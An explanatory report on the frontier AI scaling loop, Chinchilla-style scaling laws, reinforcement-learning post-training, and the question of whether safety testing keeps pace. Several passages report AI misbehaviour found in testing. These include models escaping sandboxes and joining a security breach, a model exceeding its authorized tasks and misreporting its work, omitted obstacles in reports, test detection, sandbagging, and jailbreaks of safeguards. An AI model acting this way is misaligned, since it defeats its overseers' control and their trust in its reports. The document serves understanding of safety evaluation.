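# Iterative scaling in frontier AI development, and whether safety evaluation keeps pace

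## The scaling loop and what safety testing is supposed to do in it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They work in a cycle called the scaling loop, in which they train a model with more computing power and data than the last one, test it, and then use the results, and often the model itself, to build the next one.

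In September 2023 some of these companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks. In these policies, a developer names the severe risks it will test new models for and promises to protect the models, or hold them back, if the results are bad. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. People disagree about whether developers can keep these promises while new models arrive every few months.

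### One round of the loop

A round starts with a budget, whose main item is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped guide. Finding the right model size by trial and error would be too expensive, so developers train small models first and extrapolate from them with fitted formulas called scaling laws. Meanwhile, other staff collect the training data and remove duplicates and, sometimes, examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

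The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which let people test it before it is finished. The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give checkpoints to four outside assessors. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a benchmark score may not be informative before a model has had its later training.

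Most of that later training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. The score can reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, come from an automatic checker. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They also report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer. OpenAI noted in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that scheduled its safety tests only around big pre-training runs would therefore miss some of the improvements.

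Employees often get a model before anyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment (employees using the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps its models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no live internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the sandboxes are secure. These precautions are recent. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

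Before release, the developer usually runs its fullest round of safety tests and publishes the results in a system card. Some developers also have outside organisations test the model. METR, the British government's AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Release can also happen in stages. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September 2026 and to other paying customers afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic releases the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards and is broadly available, and as Mythos 5.2, which organisations have to apply to use.

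By this time the next round has usually begun. Developers collect feedback from users and keep training the current model, so it gains abilities without a new pre-training run. They also use the model to help develop its successor. METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, uses this figure to dispute Anthropic's more modest assessment, though METR's estimate concerned a model Anthropic was using internally, not Mythos 5.2. Because the rounds overlap, tests of the newest public model may not cover the newest model a developer has.

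### Testing to improve and testing to decide

Much of the testing in the loop is unrelated to safety. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets people compare models with each other and over time. Developers use benchmarks to decide what to work on next and then to market the result. For example, OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A disappointing score there would have sent engineers back to improve the model without anyone asking whether it was safe to continue.

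Developers are supposed to use safety testing to decide whether to proceed and under what protection. The tasks can be the same as those in capability testing, but a benchmark becomes a safety test only when a rule ties its result to a decision. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 with safeguards off. This ability is a selling point for customers who want to repair software. It is also why Fable 5.2, the widely available version, blocks requests to write code that exploits such flaws. The Frontier Model Forum likewise lists SWE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs, among the tools for judging whether a model could act dangerously on its own.

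That rule usually involves a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety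 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording of these levels may soon change.

Thresholds like these are written in words, but most tests produce numbers, so somebody has to judge whether the scores meet the threshold. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Thezvi complains that at Anthropic the scores rise with each model and the company then decides by feel whether they have risen far enough. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he would like to know in advance what biology score would lead to a different one. This is a fair request, because without such a score an outsider can hardly tell whether a model is still below the threshold or the threshold has moved.

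### Three kinds of safety test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to run one. The least demanding is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores lower on all of them, it probably needs no further study. Developers can also choose a step that experts believe stops most would-be attackers, such as skilled laboratory work, and test whether the model helps a novice complete it. The most demanding is to simulate a large part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and measure how much more often the model's users succeed.

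Each method depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. A low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or that it refused to answer. These evaluations inform the decision about how much protection the model needs and, after a Critical finding, whether development may continue under the protection it has.

Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Such results bear on which tools and networks a model may access, and whether employees or the public may use it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved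 the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had shown the model going beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and in some cases misreporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Safeguard tests are attacks on the protections around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous ones. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get past the safeguards generally, and did not find one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the safeguards fit for general release based on its work on them. Earlier protections did worse. Pillay (2024), in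 *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, notes that when the American and British AI Safety Institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the American testers got around the built-in safeguards in most cases. Developers use the results of safeguard tests to decide who may have the model and which requests to block.

A single release can involve all of these. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It was also easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

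The tests also depend on one another. If a model shows strong dangerous capabilities, its safeguards have to meet a higher standard. A poorly aligned model might deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, making the results unreliable. A classifier that blocks a malicious customer's request offers little protection when the model itself takes a harmful step during legitimate work.

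### What keeping pace would require

Safety testing keeps pace with the loop if it meets four conditions.

The first is timing. Developers must finish the test before the model can cause harm. For years that seemed to mean before release, but the Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards at all stages of training. OpenAI went further that September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI says it is still building towards the full version, a safety case (an evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe).

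The range condition requires that a test can still detect differences between models. Researchers introduced GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, in 2018 and considered it solved within a year. Models matched human performance on its harder replacement within two years. A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top. This is a nuisance on a commercial benchmark, but it is more serious on a safety test, because a slightly more dangerous model and a much more dangerous one get the same score.

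A test is valid only if its result reflects how the model behaves outside the test. Suspicions about being tested appeared more often in outputs from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those from any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall in sandbox escapes from 39% to 3.1% may well be a real improvement, but some of it may come from models detecting the test, and the percentages cannot separate the two effects. Bengio and colleagues regard such detection as a general trend that has made reliable testing before release harder.

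Safety testing also needs consequence, meaning that a bad result can hold up the next step. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Most such commitments are voluntary, and a developer loses money by acting on them. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Pillay that companies have a perverse incentive, since the fewer problems they find, the better for them. Still, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a bad result can stop a release. It did not stop the loop, as OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that developers must also be willing to withhold further scaling when they lack confidence in safety.

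A test can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Suppose a developer has 100 practice break-ins on simulated company networks and runs them on every new model before any employee may use it. If a model solves at least ten more than its predecessor did, nobody may use it until the security team has reviewed it. The test happens early enough, and managers obey the rule; last year they held a model back for a month. But the previous model solved 97 of the 100 and the new one solves 98, so no model can now score high enough to trigger a review. The simulated networks also have no defenders, which makes the score of 98 poor evidence of what the model could do to a real company. The developer could add harder break-ins so that the test can measure further improvement, but it still would not know whether the scores carry over to a defended network.

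## How small training runs are used to plan larger ones

A developer usually gets only one attempt at its largest training run, so its engineers must choose the model's size and the amount of training text in advance. They fit scaling laws to small runs and use them to estimate, often quite accurately, how well the finished model will predict text. A safety team cannot tell from these estimates which dangerous skills the model will have.

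### Fitting a curve to small runs

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and average this over a long text. The average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

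Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find out how loss depends on size and data. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To work out what each run cost, the researchers could use a simple approximation:

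C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count for six models, and the two differed by 10% at most.

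With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. The researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. The smallest models had too few parameters to do well and the largest had seen too little text, so the best size for each budget was in between. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the best sizes lay close to a straight line. The researchers extended this line to the compute DeepMind had used to train an earlier model, Gopher, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets.

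They also fitted a formula to all their runs at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word another person will write. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A computer searches for the five constants that best fit the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

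DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. According to the curves, it should have used the same compute to train a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters on far more text. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained such a model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

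Earlier small runs had misled developers. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, which engineers usually reduce as a run goes on. Kaplan's group used the same long schedule for every run and judged short training by models partway through it, which made short training look worse than it was. Several companies went on to build enormous models and train them on about 300 billion tokens each, so the flaw in the small experiments wasted compute in some of the most expensive runs of the time.

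### Ten times the compute

Chinchilla is a convenient starting point for an example. Its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a developer now has ten times as much compute and multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by √10, about 3.16. The new model has 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens. The published constants give these losses:

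| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/N^0.34 | 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083 | 406.4 / 7,200 = 0.056 |
| B/D^0.28 | 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163 | 410.7 / 3,475 = 0.118 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 |

With ten times the compute, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises only from about 14.4% to 15.5%, and the loss falls by about 0.07. The next tenfold increase would reduce the loss by only about 0.05.

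The equal split between parameters and tokens is an approximation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). This ratio stays constant only if α and β are equal. With the published values, it should rise by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute.

Those values turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. One of DeepMind's lead authors then found the cause. The team had averaged the errors over its data points instead of adding them up, and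 the software had stopped searching too early.

With the new constants, unrounded, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.92, an improvement about a quarter smaller than the original formula predicts. DeepMind's version of the formula implies training a model at Chinchilla's scale on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. DeepMind had reached a similar ratio with its other methods, which is probably why the mistake did not harm Chinchilla.

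These constants are not universal. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of text and got an E of about 1.87 and, having required α and β to be equal, 0.353 for both. A developer therefore has to fit its own curve to its own data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best choice only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of customers may instead prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, because it will be cheaper to run.

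### How far ahead the curve can reach

A formula can fit the runs it was made from very well and still fail on a larger one. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps the largest models out of the fit and uses them only to check its predictions. The Chinchilla formula fits DeepMind's original runs well as a whole, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the jump in compute grows. In *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error on one set of runs was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A newer formula had about half the Chinchilla formula's error inside the range but was only slightly more accurate far outside it.

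Developers can do better than this when they control every detail of their own small runs. OpenAI gave an early public example with GPT-4 in March 2023. It had fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, it used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately.

Small runs take little compute, so engineers also use them to test ideas, such as a new way of adjusting the parameters or a new mixture of training text. They move an idea to larger models only if it keeps lowering the loss. For Chinchilla, DeepMind compared Adam, the algorithm that had adjusted Gopher's parameters, with a variant called AdamW on models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. AdamW did better on both. The researchers then tested AdamW together with more precise parameter storage on a 680-million-parameter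 model, and used both changes in Chinchilla. They also tested their advice about model size with small runs. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, they trained one model of roughly the size that Kaplan's group would have recommended and a smaller one sized according to their own curves. The smaller model did better, and they went on to a run with almost 600 times the compute.

These tests are easy to get wrong. AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training, so an engineer who had stopped the comparison halfway to save money would have rejected the better method. An idea can also help small models and do nothing for large ones, so it is safer to compare two whole curves than two individual models.

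A better training method can improve a model as much as adding chips can. Researchers measure this with effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. If a new method reaches a given loss with half the usual compute, it doubles the developer's effective compute. In the worked example, an idea that lowered Chinchilla's loss by 0.07 would have had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. Predictions of the next model based only on chip counts leave out these gains.

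### How fast compute grows, and what could slow it

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that rate, it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The estimate is now old, and outsiders can only make rough guesses about the compute used in more recent runs because most leading developers no longer publish it.

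The supply of text is one limit on this growth. If a developer splits extra compute equally between parameters and tokens, it needs about three times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Developers can reuse text or have models write more, but Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on the same text twice, so their formula is a poor guide to how much this helps. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention work in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

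A developer can draw less power for a training run by letting it take longer. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Ten thousand of these chips would finish the worked example's run of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days. A run a hundred times larger would need a million chips to finish as quickly, and they would draw 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. With 100,000 chips, the larger run would draw only 150 megawatts but last nearly six months. By then, competitors might have better chips and methods, which would be difficult to add to a run already under way.

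### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers normally keep their losses secret because the figures would reveal their progress to competitors. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He did so to support a proposal that developers agree on limits to further development based partly on this number. The figures measure how well each model predicts a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that was excluded from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

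| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | New abilities that he cannot specify |

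These numbers are much lower than Chinchilla's, but the gap doesn't measure progress, because DeepMind and OpenAI tested their models on different text, and code is more repetitive than most prose. The differences within OpenAI's series are larger than they look. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

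The decline was very uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A steep fall followed from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes the faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. He gives AI a smaller share of the credit, although he says it has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

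A safety team that used loss alone to measure danger would have seen almost no change during the long flat stretch, even though OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years. They improved because the company trained them to reason with reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower perplexity.

Part of the flat stretch might also be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. If a tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token becomes harder to predict, and the loss can rise without the model getting worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits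 the test text is small.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring loss per byte of text in future, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer. Developers would still have to agree on a test text. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers raise the more basic objection that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

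Pachocki also admits that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The Chinchilla formula represents this floor as the constant E, which small runs can estimate only roughly. DeepMind put E at 1.69 and Epoch AI put it at 1.82, though both fitted the same formula to largely the same runs. The 0.13 difference is greater than the improvement from ten times the compute in the worked example. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, the models would be changing fastest while the loss curve was flattening.

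### Why a predictable loss does not predict a dangerous skill

Pachocki matched skills to losses after OpenAI had built the models. He says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Even if OpenAI had known that a planned model would reach a loss of about 0.76, it might not have known that the model would start solving open problems in mathematics. Thezvi doubts that the lower loss caused the mathematical results, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

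Average loss can hide a large improvement in a particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text belongs to code that exploits a security flaw, and a new model reduces the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. This would lower the average loss by only 0.00002, which is too little to notice in figures that OpenAI reports to two decimal places.

Chinchilla shows how unevenly individual skills can change when average loss falls. It predicted every part of a large and varied text collection better than Gopher did, and it beat Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. It did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. Some of these tests are short, so chance may explain part of the difference. Chinchilla's lower loss did not come with less toxic output either. When Hoffmann and colleagues had both models write 25,000 passages without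 a prompt, an automatic classifier gave them almost the same average toxicity score, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

People who forecast such scores directly also had trouble. In 2021, a group of 73 experienced forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla had passed the June 2023 figure by March 2022.

OpenAI had more success predicting a skill when it averaged over many tasks. Before GPT-4 was finished, OpenAI researchers predicted how often it would solve a selected set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They averaged the logarithm of the success rate across the problems, and this average improved smoothly with compute. Results on individual problems were less regular, and larger models sometimes did worse on a problem than smaller ones. Safety teams often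 care about something closer to an individual problem, such as whether a model can complete a particular step in making a weapon.

Researchers disagree about how suddenly skills appear as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the task.

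Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that the way a test is scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). That rises to 11% at 80% per token, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

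This explains many of the jumps but perhaps not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. That supports Pachocki's view that loss is worth tracking, but the researchers found the thresholds by testing existing models.

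For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An attack on a computer network that fails at the last of ten steps has still failed, and an attacker whose success rate rises from 3% to 35% has become much more dangerous, even if each step improved smoothly. Partial credit can give a warning, though. A team that had measured success on each step could have seen the rise from 70% to 80% and roughly estimated how often the whole attack would succeed at 90%. But it would have had to know the steps in advance and test them separately, and in real attacks there may be several routes to the same goal. Developers can forecast a particular skill only if someone has already chosen it and built a way to measure it. Pachocki expects new abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and he says the company may not be testing for them yet.

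## How test results become training data in reinforcement learning

A developer that can measure a skill automatically can usually train a model on it too, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL) in post-training, the stage after pre-training. When a model fails a capability test, engineers therefore know what to train next. A bad result on a test for dangerous abilities has no such built-in next step, so someone has to decide what to do about it.

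### One round of post-training

Engineers start with a collection of tasks, each with a prompt that tells the model what to do, an environment in which it can act, and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. People in the industry call these packages RL environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website. The model clicks and types to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

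The model attempts each task many times. In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the training software compares the score of each attempt with the average for that task. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

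The tasks therefore have to be hard, but not so hard that the model never solves them. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, the model has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Researchers run a fixed set of tests on successive checkpoints to see whether the training is working. Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, explains in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* that a developer may have hundreds of unreleased checkpoints for every model it releases. Successive checkpoints differ so little that researchers often have to run the same test task dozens of times to detect an improvement.

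According to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), the startup builds RL environments around the kinds of failures it finds when testing frontier models, and sells these environments to AI developers. In August 2026, Halluminate gave seven frontier models 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51%. Some models left required changes out of a document or relied on outdated information. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that the environments have to become twice as complex every six to eight months to remain useful for the best models.

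Engineers can also train a model to imitate successful attempts directly, which takes only one good attempt per task instead of a mixture of good and bad ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that developers keep the logs of earlier runs, use them in various stages of training, and reuse the environments for later models.

### What more RL compute buys

The scaling laws for pre-training predict loss, but RL engineers want to know how many tasks a model will solve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a curve that levels off:

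R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after RL training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. In the largest run, B was 1.70. At that value, a model makes 76% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 91% at four times C_mid, and doubling the compute again adds only six percentage points.

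Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They set aside 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. To test extrapolation, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law, the type of formula developers use for pre-training, predicted 100% from the same results.

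The ceiling also depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other changes only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. As with Adam and AdamW in pre-training, some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones.

A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this curve with a simpler one on which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. Meta had reported steady gains of this kind in training its Muse Spark model. Cheng and colleagues trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, and both curves fitted the results almost perfectly. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, which has no ceiling, while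 the version trained on mathematics and code levelled off, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from the first 200 steps.

The forecasts were also better in mathematics than in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts mainly on problems from the same collection as the training problems, where performance is easiest to forecast. Forecasting a dangerous skill is usually harder for a safety team, because the developer is training the model on something else.

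Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. Cheng and colleagues compared how often models solved a problem at the first attempt with how often they solved it at least once in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, RL usually improved first-attempt success but reduced success within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that was very hard for the original Qwen model, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. They argue that RL could produce both patterns by changing only how often a model uses each strategy it already has.

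If a model can complete a dangerous task about once in 1,000 attempts, a safety test with ten attempts has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A later round of reinforcement learning could make that rare success common.

### When a test is also a training environment

A capability test has the same three parts as an RL environment: a prompt, an environment and a grader. Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, says the two differ largely in how people use them. In training, RL software uses the scores to adjust the model, while in testing, researchers use them to choose between training methods. Developers want large numbers of varied tasks for training, but will pay more for each test task because they run it so often and need its score to be reliable.

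The data company Scale sells material for both training and testing models. Its catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, includes training tasks for raising scores on RLI, Scale's own benchmark of freelance work such as animation and game development. Scale says that it selects tasks on which the best models still fail and keeps its training data separate from benchmark test sets. The catalogue also offers qualified organisations a set of simulated break-ins for measuring how well a model can hack. A developer could train a model on any such test that has an automatic grader.

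Measuring a skill makes it easier to train because whoever measures it has to define success. Mechanize gave models 24 hours to write software that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The same game and button presses always produce the same pictures, so a computer can check the software frame by frame. Most models tested only whether a game would start, and their software often failed once someone began to play. Engineers could use the frame-by-frame check to reward a model for finding such faults. However, models would need many different programs to imitate, because a model that practises one task too often learns little that carries over to others.

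### Buying tasks and generating them

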